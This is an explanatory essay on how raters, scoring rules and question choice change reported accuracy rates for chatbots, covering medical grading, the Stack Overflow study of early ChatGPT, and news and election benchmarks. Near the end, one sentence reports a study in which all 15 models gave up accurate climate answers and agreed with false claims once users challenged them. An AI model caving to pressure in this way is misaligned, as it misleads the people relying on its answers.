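Raters agree most easily when the question has a fixed answer. In *How does ChatGPT-4 preform on non-English national medical licensing examination*, two physicians who had trained on 20 exam questions and used set criteria needed a third physician for only 2.7% of the items. Raters with an answer key for Natural Questions and TriviaQA also agreed closely.

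A simpler way to raise agreement is to use fewer grades. *CQA-Eval* (2025) merged a five-point scale for clinical answers into three points because the intermediate options added variability but no value. This avoids disagreements about small differences between answers, but the scores no longer record those differences.

Criteria can't guarantee that the raters are right. Two members of Gu's team developed the list of required elements, and all five reviewers could have repeated any mistake in it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly found that when language models graded answers on a test of summaries, clarifying the criteria made them agree more with one another but no more with human experts.

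Experts still disagree in some cases when they grade answers against specific criteria. In the HealthBench data, physicians split in more than a fifth of cases, mostly for reasons Borgohain and Mariathas could not identify. Consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, perhaps because each verdict was a yes or no on one specific criterion. Adding missing context to the questions should help, but would probably remove only a small part of the disagreement, since the labels for uncertainty explained about 3% of it.

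### What a third judge can change

A third judge helps most when one judge makes an isolated mistake. Any two of the other physicians would have outvoted the one who accepted 240 gray. In *Benchmarking large language models’ performances for myopia care*, three eye specialists graded each answer as good, borderline or poor, and the majority decided. If all three chose different grades, the answer counted as poor. This rule is cautious, but a three-way split lowers the accuracy rate even if the answer was correct.

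A majority vote doesn't remove differences in strictness, because the result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose the three most lenient radiation oncologists had voted. One of them never rejected an answer, so the panel would have rejected an answer only if the other two both did. One of those two rejected only 4 of the 25 answers, so the panel would have passed at least 21 (84%). The three strictest physicians would probably have passed fewer.

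Discussion can do more than a vote, since raters may notice something they had missed. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tested this with recordings of sleeping patients. Groups of three experts assigned each half-minute of a recording to a stage of sleep and disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments. They then reviewed the disputed segments in turn, citing the official rules and reading one another's reasons. The task is quite unlike grading a chatbot, but even with detailed written rules, 37% of the disagreements remained after three rounds.

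Some disagreements come from different views of what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists grade 360 replies from GPT-5 and three other models to invented messages about mental health. (One of the ten researchers worked at Microsoft, and the others were at universities or had no stated company affiliation.) The psychiatrists had shared instructions and a calibrated set of criteria, but their agreement was low, with ICCs from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. More training in the same criteria is unlikely to change such convictions, and adding a fourth psychiatrist would not have resolved the disagreement.

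Experts can agree more closely, even on this subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians graded chatbot conversations about suicide risk using structured criteria and regular check-ins, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when two of them disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Averaging those verdicts would give a middling score that neither clinician chose.

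## Programming questions from Stack Overflow

Raters should find it easier to agree about programming answers than medical ones, because they can often run the code to check them. The best-known programming evaluation used questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The site had banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many of them could mislead people. In *Who Answers It Better?*, four Purdue University researchers reported that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions were incorrect (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, preprint 2023, final version 2024).

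### How the researchers chose 517 questions

Kabir and colleagues started with a copy of Stack Overflow's posts from March 2023 and kept only questions with an accepted answer, meaning one the asker had marked as the solution. They ranked the questions by views and drew from the top 10%, the middle and the bottom 10%. The popular questions averaged about 28,750 views and the unpopular ones 42.

They also divided the questions by type and by whether they were posted before or after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Conceptual questions ask for an explanation, how-to questions ask for a method, and debugging questions ask why some code doesn't work. A program guessed the type from each title, and the researchers threw out the questions it had misclassified. This left near-equal groups, which are good for comparing one group with another. The overall rate is harder to interpret, because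 a question viewed by 42 people counts as much as one viewed by 28,750.

Two of the researchers pasted each question's title, text and tags into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and kept the first answer. Kabir and colleagues acknowledged that they had not allowed for the follow-up questions a programmer can ask after a poor answer. They also asked each question only once, because five answers to each would have meant five times as much grading.

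### One error made the whole answer incorrect

The raters went through every answer sentence by sentence, checking it against the accepted answer and against documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They looked for four kinds of error:

- A factual error is a false or invented statement, such as a link to a page that doesn't exist or a claim that some function solves a problem when it doesn't.
- A conceptual error is a failure to understand the question. One user asked how to use "public" and "private" in C++, and ChatGPT explained the benefits of hiding data inside a program.
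- A code error is example code that fails to run or doesn't produce the desired result.
- A terminology error is a wrong or misused term, such as a "perl" label above code written in Python.

An answer counted as incorrect if it contained any error. By this rule, 48% of the 517 answers were correct and 52% were incorrect, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. The preprint gives the counts as 248 correct and 259 incorrect, which add up to 507. The second number is probably a misprint for 269, which is 52% of 517.

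This rule is much stricter than the rules used for most of the other 2023 rates. Wang and colleagues' raters ignored mistakes in the explanation after a direct answer, and the Vanderbilt cut-off of 5 out of 6 allowed a small mistake.

Failing an answer for any error is especially hard on long answers. If each sentence of a 14-sentence answer independently had a 95% chance of being free of errors, the whole answer would pass only 49% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would reduce this effect. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 214 for the accepted human answers. Kabir and colleagues used the human answers as a reference and did not report how many contained an error, so the study does not show whether people would have done better than 48% under the same rule.

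A strict rule makes some sense for programming, since one wrong function name can stop a program from working. But under this rule, an answer with working code also fails if its explanation misuses one term.

The raters were generous in another respect, because they counted correct answers as correct even when they differed from the accepted human answer. Only 22% of ChatGPT's answers fully agreed with the human answer, so at least 26% were correct but differed in some way. Almost half of the correct debugging answers reached the same result with different logic or functions. If the raters had required full agreement, they would have reported an accuracy of about 22%.

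### How much of the 52% was about facts

Kabir and colleagues found conceptual errors in 54% of cases, factual errors in 36%, code errors in 28% and terminology errors in 12%. These percentages must be shares of the incorrect answers, because only 52% of all answers contained any error. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some answers had several kinds of error.

About 97 of the 517 answers (19%) therefore contained a factual error. The researchers liken using the wrong function or library in code to a factual error, and these mistakes made up 39% of the code errors. Including them would raise the share to roughly 24%, or less if they often occurred in answers that already had a factual error. Conceptual errors were more common, appearing in about 28% of all answers. Stack Overflow posts tend to be long and detailed, and ChatGPT often focused on the wrong part or gave general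 advice that missed the problem.

This doesn't mean that ChatGPT would have answered 81% of open factual questions correctly. Many of the Stack Overflow questions asked for a fix or a method, and an answer can fail to give one that works without stating a false fact. The conceptual questions were the closest to factual ones, and ChatGPT did no better on them than on the rest, answering 48% correctly. But even these often needed a long explanation, which gave the raters more sentences in which to find an error. The 52% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often early ChatGPT got short factual questions wrong, even in programming.

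Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *From Conversation to Evaluation*. They used real ChatGPT conversations to create 5,529 short questions about software, each with one fixed answer. A GPT-3.5 model answered 67.7% of the harder half correctly, according to an AI grader that agreed with human graders on 91% of verdicts. Some of the researchers worked for Huawei, which sells AI tools for programmers.

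Questions of this kind are only a small part of what programmers ask. Requests for knowledge made up 39.6% of the software conversations that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than requests for code (32.3%). But they found only 17% of the 1,000 knowledge conversations they checked suitable for a test with fixed answers. In many of the others, ChatGPT's answer was wrong or several answers would have been valid.

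### Agreement on the labels

The raters needed several attempts to agree on what counted as an error. Two of the researchers first labelled 20 answers independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.45. They discussed the differences with a third, merged or dropped overlapping labels, and relabelled ten of the same answers, which raised kappa to 0.79. After another revision, which left 19 labels, they labelled 20 new answers and reached 0.83. The 0.83 is more convincing than the 0.79 because they hadn't already discussed the answers.

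The two then split the remaining answers and labelled them separately, so about nine in ten of the 517 answers had only one judge. The work was careful by the standards of these evaluations, taking about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

The kappa of 0.83 measures agreement across all the labels, including those for repetition and irrelevant detail. It doesn't show how often the two raters agreed that an answer was correct, which is the judgment the 52% is based on. Agreement on correctness can differ from the overall figure because a single error makes an answer count as incorrect, so a disagreement over one sentence can change the result for the whole answer. Both raters also knew that ChatGPT had written every answer they were rating.

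### Popular and older questions

ChatGPT did better on popular questions than on unpopular ones, and better on questions that were older than ChatGPT itself.

| Questions | Number | Answers without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Popular (top 10% by views) | 179 | 55% |
| Average | 165 | 46% |
| Unpopular (bottom 10%) | 173 | 42% |
| Posted before 30 November 2022 | 266 | 53% |
| Posted after 30 November 2022 | 251 | 42% |
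| Conceptual | 175 | 48% |
| How-to | 170 | 47% |
| Debugging | 172 | 45% |

The differences by popularity and age are statistically significant, though the difference by popularity is only barely so. Because the groups are small, the true gap between popular and unpopular questions could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 points, and the gap between old and new ones from 3 to 20. The differences by question type could easily be due to chance.

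Kabir and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT gives more correct answers when its training data contained more about the topic. This is plausible, since many people write about popular problems and nobody had yet written about the newest ones. But GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the "old" group includes more than a year of questions posted after that date, which the model had probably learned little or nothing about. The gap between old and new questions might have been wider if the researchers had divided them at that date.

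Popular questions may also be easier, since they are likely to concern common tasks, while a question with 42 views may depend on the details of one person's code. The published results can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of training data.

Later research supports the researchers' explanation of why a question's age matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSimpleQA*, compared 100 programming questions from before 2024 with 100 later ones. A model they had trained on programming facts scored 42 on the older questions and 24 on the newer ones when it answered from memory. A system that could look up documentation scored 71 on the older questions and 68 on the newer ones. If the newer questions were inherently harder, access to documentation shouldn't have nearly closed the gap.

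Newer models have shown a similar weakness when helping with whole software projects. *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems that people had reported to real projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 26% of the problems from established projects, but 11% of those from projects created after November 2024. The researchers, who worked at Amazon, then tested it on artificial projects that used only software versions released before its training data ended, and it solved 74% of the problems. They attributed most of the gap to software changes that came too late for the model to learn, although the artificial projects also had better documentation.

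A model may also have seen the exact question and its answer in training. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) attributes much of the performance of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions to this. If the same was true of GPT-3.5, its 53% score on older questions overstates how well it would have done on new questions of the same difficulty.

### Twelve programmers choose between two answers

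Kabir and colleagues also tested whether programmers would notice the errors. They recruited 12 people by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. Each had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer side by side, unlabeled and in random order. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants could search the web and read documentation but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

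Participants preferred the human answer about 65% of the time and ChatGPT's about 35%. They failed to identify the incorrect answer 39% of the time. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, but rated the two about equally for completeness.

These results rest on only 56 pairs of ratings, with each participant completing about five questions. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95% interval is 28% to 52% for the 39% figure and 24% to 48% for the 35% figure. These intervals are too narrow, because the ratings came from only 12 people and concerned the same few answers. With five wrong answers to spot, one that was unusually hard to check could have moved the result by several points.

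Kabir and colleagues also stress that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were incorrect. But the researchers had picked five incorrect answers out of eight, so about 63% would have been incorrect if participants had ignored correctness. Participants preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could be chance.

Participants weren't told which answers came from a machine, but they guessed correctly about 81% of the time, often from the answer's formal language or length. Their opinion of ChatGPT could therefore have affected their ratings in either direction.

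The interviews are more useful than the percentages for understanding why people missed errors. Seven participants said ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. One said the answer felt like it was "trying to teach me something". Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but a study of 12 people could easily miss one. Errors were easiest to overlook when finding them required running code or reading documentation, but two participants even accepted and preferred an answer with an obvious mistake.

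Surge AI's raters had preferred ChatGPT on 70% of coding queries, twice the share in Kabir's study. But Surge compared ChatGPT with Google's search results, while Kabir's participants compared it with finished human answers, and the study deliberately showed them mostly incorrect ChatGPT answers.

### How the press reported the 52%

One of the first headlines, ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions more than 50% of the time* in August 2023, was a fair summary of the preprint, whose abstract called 52% of the answers "incorrect". The final version says more carefully that they "contain incorrect information", which better fits the rule that any error made an answer count as incorrect.

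The Register went further in *ChatGPT's odds of getting code questions correct are worse than a coin flip*, an article that Holburn (2023) forwarded to a mailing list. With a sampling error of 4 points, the true rate of correct answers could have been slightly better than 50%. A coin flip is also a strange comparison for questions that aren't multiple choice, since a random guess would almost never be right.

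Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers in about a third of the comparisons. The same article reported that ChatGPT had fooled a third of the participants, but the share of comparisons doesn't show how many people were fooled. In the preprint's results, participants failed to identify the incorrect answer in 39.34% of cases. The abstract mistakenly gave that figure as the share of ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, and the article repeated the mistake.

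A ZDNet article quoted by Jerz (2023) misstated the number of questions as 512 and suggested that readers reconsider using ChatGPT for such prompts. This advice doesn't follow from an average over equal-sized groups of questions, because ChatGPT was more likely than the average suggests to answer common questions about established software correctly, and less likely to do so for rare or new problems.

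News outlets reported the 52% figure again after the conference in May 2024, when GPT-4 had been available for over a year. Novak (2024), in *ChatGPT is wrong a lot when it answers programming questions, study says*, called the study "stunning" and new, and wrote in the present tense that ChatGPT answers incorrectly 52% of the time. Government Technology's *How often does ChatGPT answer programming questions incorrectly?* opened with "52 percent of the time." Of the later articles, Xataka On's *We Thought ChatGPT Was Great for Programming* did tell readers that the answers came from GPT-3.5, though its headline also said that half of them were wrong.

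In the study, ChatGPT misinterpreted the context of the question in 54% of its incorrect answers. *Purdue Study* (2024), the study's entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that wrongly applies this figure to all the questions.

### How newer models compare

Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered 6 correctly. They concluded that its rate of inaccuracy was still high, but 6 out of 21 isn't GPT-4's overall accuracy rate, because they left out every question that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. If GPT-4 had got all of those right, its overall rate would have been about 63% (55% to 74%, allowing for sampling error on the 21 questions). It would presumably have got some of them wrong, which would lower the figure.

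By 2025, models did much better, and Kim and colleagues found accuracy of 70% to 83% on questions in the style of Stack Overflow. Those results may not be directly comparable with the 48%, because few evaluators mark an answer wrong for a single incorrect term. The strongest assistants of late 2026 are much better than those models.

On short factual questions about programming, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 62.9 and the older GPT-4o scored 46.7. An AI graded the answers, and each score is the average of SimpleQA's two accuracy measures. Such scores need care because they depend on how the questions were chosen. GPT-4o scored 61.9% on Zhang and colleagues' harder questions, below the 67.7% of the much older GPT-3.5, but they had made that set harder by removing the questions that GPT-4o and three other models had all answered correctly. If GPT-4o answered those questions correctly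 again, it would score about 81% on the whole collection.

Even models far better than early ChatGPT score very low under strict grading. For *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 15 questions about the code of real software projects, three times each. Three of the researchers graded every answer by hand against a detailed rubric and agreed almost perfectly. Two of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, which make some of the models. With partial credit, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 each scored 69% and GPT-5 scored 68%, but no model answered more than 2 of the 15 questions completely correctly on all three attempts.

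An answer counted as completely correct in that test only if it included every required point and had no errors, which was a stricter rule than Kabir's. The researchers found false or invented statements in Grok 4's answers to 6 of the 15 questions. Its accuracy could therefore be 13% if an answer must earn full marks every time, or 60% if it only has to avoid false statements. With 15 questions, either figure could be off by 20 points or more.

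## Journalists and fact-checkers grading chatbots in 2025 and 2026

The answer to a question about news or public services can change overnight, so an assistant that searches the web has to find the current answer and ignore older pages. In 2025 and 2026, news organisations, fact-checkers and research groups tested how well assistants do this.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. It published the first results in October as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a 15 October article that appears to cover the same report, names them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

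For this first report, the charity's staff wrote a benchmark answer to each of 22 questions and graded the chatbots' repeated answers by hand on five criteria. Some questions were simple factual queries, and others concerned contested subjects, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

| Criterion | What the raters looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that fit the evidence | Reliable, accurate answers to many of the questions |
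| Transparency | Good sources, and openness about uncertainty | Uneven attribution to sources |
| Timeliness | Current information | Some old policies and figures presented as current |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings | Clear failures in a handful of cases |
| Civic responsibility | Balance, and no spreading of misinformation | No model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions |

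Full Fact called the overall picture mixed. Twenty-two questions are too few for a precise accuracy rate. If a chatbot got 20 right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 72% to 97%. Asking the same questions every day for 70 days doesn't solve this problem, because the answers still cover only 22 questions.

Several models also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer may be right for England but wrong for Scotland. A rater whose benchmark answer lists the differences will mark it down, but a user in England who checks it against her own situation will find nothing wrong.

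Daily repetition measures consistency, which most of the 2023 evaluations could not do. Suppose two chatbots are each 95% accurate. One always answers the same 95% of questions correctly and gets the rest wrong. The other has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly on any day, so over ten weeks it gets each question wrong on about three or four days. A one-day test with enough questions would give both the same score, but asking again the next day would often expose a mistake by the second chatbot and never one by the first.

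Full Fact found more than one kind of failure. In one case, a model stopped answering coherently, which a user would at least notice. An answer that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday is more troublesome, because someone who asks only on Sunday has no reason to suspect the error.

Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, built a test called Humanity's First Exam to measure the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The best result was 92.4%, for a rival company's model, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. That model failed at least once on about one easy question in 13.

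Two months earlier, the charity had published a much more negative analysis, in which it asked chatbots about fake content and false claims already circulating online (Full Fact, 2026). Several models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity had published its own articles on the claims. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in this trial.

The models may have changed between the two tests, but the questions probably explain more of the difference. A web search for a new false claim may find mostly pages that repeat it, while voter ID and asylum support have official guidance and years of news coverage.

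### Tracing news excerpts to their source

One alarming figure from 2025 comes from a test of whether AI search tools could identify where a piece of news text came from, not of their general factual accuracy. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, ran the test, and Columbia Journalism Review described it in March 2025 in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

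The researchers randomly selected ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, a beta version of Grok-3, and Gemini. Each tool had to name the article's headline, original publisher, publication date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025). Perplexity answered 37% of its queries incorrectly.

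This error rate measures how often chatbots fail to identify the article a paragraph came from, not how often they answer factual questions incorrectly. A chatbot may correctly name the winner of an election without being able to find the article that a given paragraph came from. It can also identify an article correctly and then misreport what is in it.

The task also had four parts, and a reply that names the right publisher but gives a broken link is a different kind of failure from a false statement about the news.

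The researchers deliberately chose excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. This guaranteed Google a perfect record, so although the test shows that the articles were findable, it can't show how often Google would have succeeded with random excerpts.

Some of the publishers blocked the tools' web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically), so a tool that respected the block might have been unable to read the article and should then have said so. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the chatbots were generally bad at declining to answer and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Paid versions gave confidently incorrect answers more often than free ones. These findings are more relevant to factual questions than the 60% figure, because a tool that guesses at a source may also guess at a fact.

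In May 2026, more than a year after the Tow Center's test, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cited a "complete-failure rate" of 57% for ChatGPT Search, apparently from that test. The article used the figure to argue that chatbots were unreliable for voters, such as someone asking for the address of a polling place, but the Tow Center had tested tracing quotations, which is a different task from looking up an address.

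The figure was also out of date. The Tow Center had tested Grok-2 and an early Grok-3, while researchers who tested election questions in June 2026 used Grok 4.3. The newer tools might still be bad at citing news, but a test from March 2025 can't show whether they are.

### Significant issues and factual errors

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a much broader study in October 2025. They worked with 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages, and journalists reviewed assistants' answers to questions about news and current affairs.

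The main result was that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Bersin (2025), in *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers*, treated this as an error rate, but an answer could have a significant issue, such as a missing or misleading source, without being false.

The German broadcaster DW, which took part, found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its own questions and problems with accuracy in 29%. The pass rate for these answers is therefore 47% if any significant issue counts as a failure, and 71% if only accuracy problems do.

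Some of the factual errors were simple. One assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, and another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. A test such as SimpleQA would not have caught these mistakes, because its questions must have answers that never change. People who rely on chatbots for news often ask questions whose answers do change.

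The study counts as independent, but the participating organisations have an interest in the result because chatbots repackage their journalism and may take some of their audience. After the BBC's first study, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested adding independent reviewers and a comparison with human error rates. Independent reviewers would matter less for clear facts, such as Merz being chancellor, than for judgments about context or sourcing, where a journalist may expect more than an ordinary reader does.

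The EBU and BBC reported improvements since the BBC's first study but warned that the results from all 22 organisations were not directly comparable with those of that study.

In May 2026, the company Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. The pass rate for election answers is therefore 10% if all three criteria count and 64% if only factual errors do.

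Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers across all subjects had at least one verifiable error, such as a wrong date or number. As in the Stack Overflow study, even a long answer counted toward this figure if it had one mistake.

The graders were AI models that Forum AI had adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of human experts 86% of the time. If that rate applies to the verdicts on factual errors, and every disagreement went in the same direction, the experts' own figure could have been as low as 16% or as high as 44%. The disagreements probably partly cancelled out.

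Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta, whose chatbot was not among the four. Brown hoped the study would make AI companies more accountable, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Anthropic responded that it would welcome reviewing the underlying data.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

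The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group, ran a more transparent election test in June 2026 and published it in September. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) analysed 2,400 answers from six models. For each of ten US states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search enabled.

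The tests used the free default models, so the results don't describe the strongest models of 2026. The table shows how many answers to the ordinary questions were both accurate and complete. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops the researchers reported.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
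| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% to 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Each model's English figure is based on 150 answers. Chance could explain the five-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not the gap of about 18 points between Gemini and the next model. Meta's result is less comparable than the others because the researchers had to type questions into its chatbot by hand, while they reached the other five models through developer interfaces. Those interfaces may lack election safeguards that the companies build into their consumer apps.

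#### What counted as a good answer

The researchers used official sources to compile a full answer to each ordinary question, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes in the law. A language model compared each reply with the reference answer and flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then graded the replies by hand. Seeing a list of possible omissions may have made the analysts stricter about completeness.

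Of the English answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. The accuracy rate is 71% if all three groups count as wrong, about 88% if incomplete or unclear answers count as correct, and about 94% if outdated answers do too.

The 71% is probably the most useful of these figures for a voter who won't check any further. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the answers could seriously mislead people. That figure excludes incomplete answers, even though their grading rules counted an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected.

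Many of the errors came from recent changes in the law. Arizona voters had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature that officials could not match, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. A court ruled in 2025 that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope was not enough to invalidate a Pennsylvania postal ballot, but all six models said, in at least one language, that it was. Muse Spark also twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

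Web search evidently didn't prevent these mistakes, though not searching may have been worse. The researchers think the models probably hadn't searched the web when they gave answers without citations. Only a third of those answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

#### The same fact in a different question

Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on their postal ballots. If they leave it out, officials can still verify the ballot by its signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check.

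Three broader questions about postal voting produced another 36 answers that could have explained the rule. Only nine mentioned the number, and four of those also mentioned the signature check. The other five would have left a voter thinking that a ballot without the number was invalid. The models could evidently find the right information, but they often left it out unless the question asked about it. An evaluator who asked only the direct question would have concluded that they handled the rule well.

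Because the researchers asked each question only once per model and language, they describe the differences between models and states as indicative, not exact.

#### Spanish answers and leading questions

Spanish answers did worse mainly because they left more out. Incomplete or ambiguous replies accounted for about 64% of the 16-point drop. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Literal translation also caused some confusion, such as between polling places and county election offices. Differences in grading could also have contributed, so the analysts compared the English and Spanish answers side by side for the 25 questions where the grades differed most.

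The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, and most of the rest were ambiguous. A language model graded the answers, and people checked a 5% sample, or about 30 answers.

The models did best on well-known allegations of past election fraud, which journalists had already debunked many times. They did worse on vaguer concerns, and five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's completed ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore regard the high refutation rates as a best case that may not extend to new or local rumours.

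#### Other tests before the midterms

States United's *AI and Elections* reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions. Michael Pomante, a researcher at the group, said the tools often relied on crowdsourced websites instead of official ones.

The Washington Post tested AI-generated voter guides and found invented races, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026). A voter guide has to get the district, the offices and every candidate right, which leaves many more chances for error than a question about one deadline.

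### Questions built around false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests how chatbots handle provably false claims. In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, up from 18% a year earlier.

One question was whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio. Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated it as fact, and that several linked to a Russian propaganda network as their source. Web search could make an answer worse in this case because the propaganda sites were among the pages it found.

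NewsGuard's 35% is far above the 1% to 2% of answers that endorsed a false claim in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test. Some of the difference may come from better models, since the tests were about nine months apart. The tests also used different claims. Reporters had covered American election fraud for years, while far fewer people had written about what Grosu did or didn't say.

The British consumer group Which? asked chatbots a question that misstated the annual ISA allowance (the amount people can put into tax-free savings each year) as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, according to TechRound. Someone who followed that advice could have broken the tax rules.

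The chatbots also made mistakes on questions that weren't designed to trick them. Which? reported that ChatGPT, when asked "Do I need travel insurance?", wrongly said it was compulsory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. British visitors who don't need a visa aren't required to have it.

In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models eventually gave up accurate answers about the climate when users challenged them, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). Most evaluations stop after the first reply, so they would have counted the original answers as correct.

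The error rates from these tests depend on how often the evaluators include such difficult cases. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 35% of questions built around a false claim and on 3% of all others. If questions built around a false claim make up 2% of what somebody asks, the chatbot will be wrong 3.6% of the time. If they make up 20%, it will be wrong 9.4% of the time. None of these tests measured how often people ask such questions.

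Only 7% of online news consumers used AI chatbots to get news in 2025, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited by DW, so error rates on current affairs were relevant to a minority of them. For that minority, these rates were more relevant than scores on questions whose answers never change.

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue chose ten states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or controversies, and they warn against treating the results as typical of the whole country. Results varied widely even among these states, with 7% of answers outdated or inaccurate in Georgia and 28% in Ohio. But de la Fuente and colleagues also point out that elections get far more official guidance and news coverage than most civic matters. A chatbot might therefore do worse on an obscure local procedure, even if nobody designed the question to be hard.

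## How question choice, raters and scoring rules change the rate

Human graders have rated early ChatGPT's accuracy at between 48% and 100%. The table lists these results and some for other models. Most of the studies support more than one rate, but the table gives only one for each test.

| Model and date | Questions | Raters | What counted as correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ChatGPT, April 2023 | 3,020 Google queries (Natural Questions) | One person with an answer key | Direct answer agrees with the key | 73.0% (or 63.0%) |
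| GPT-4, April 2023 | The same 3,020 queries | Another person with the key | Same rule | 78.8% |
| Text-davinci-003, April 2023 | The same 3,020 queries | Same person as for early ChatGPT | Same rule | 65.5% |
| Early ChatGPT, April 2023 | 1,938 quiz questions (TriviaQA) | Same person, with a key | Same rule | 84.45% |
| Text-davinci-003, 2023 | 301 unfiltered queries from Natural Questions | Two blinded researchers, plus a third for disagreements | Answer is true | 71.4% |
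| Early ChatGPT, early 2023 | 180 questions from 17 medical specialties | The physician who wrote the question | At least 5 out of 6 | 57.8% |
| Early ChatGPT, 2023 | 25 questions on radiation oncology | Six oncologists | All six find it acceptable or better | 48% |
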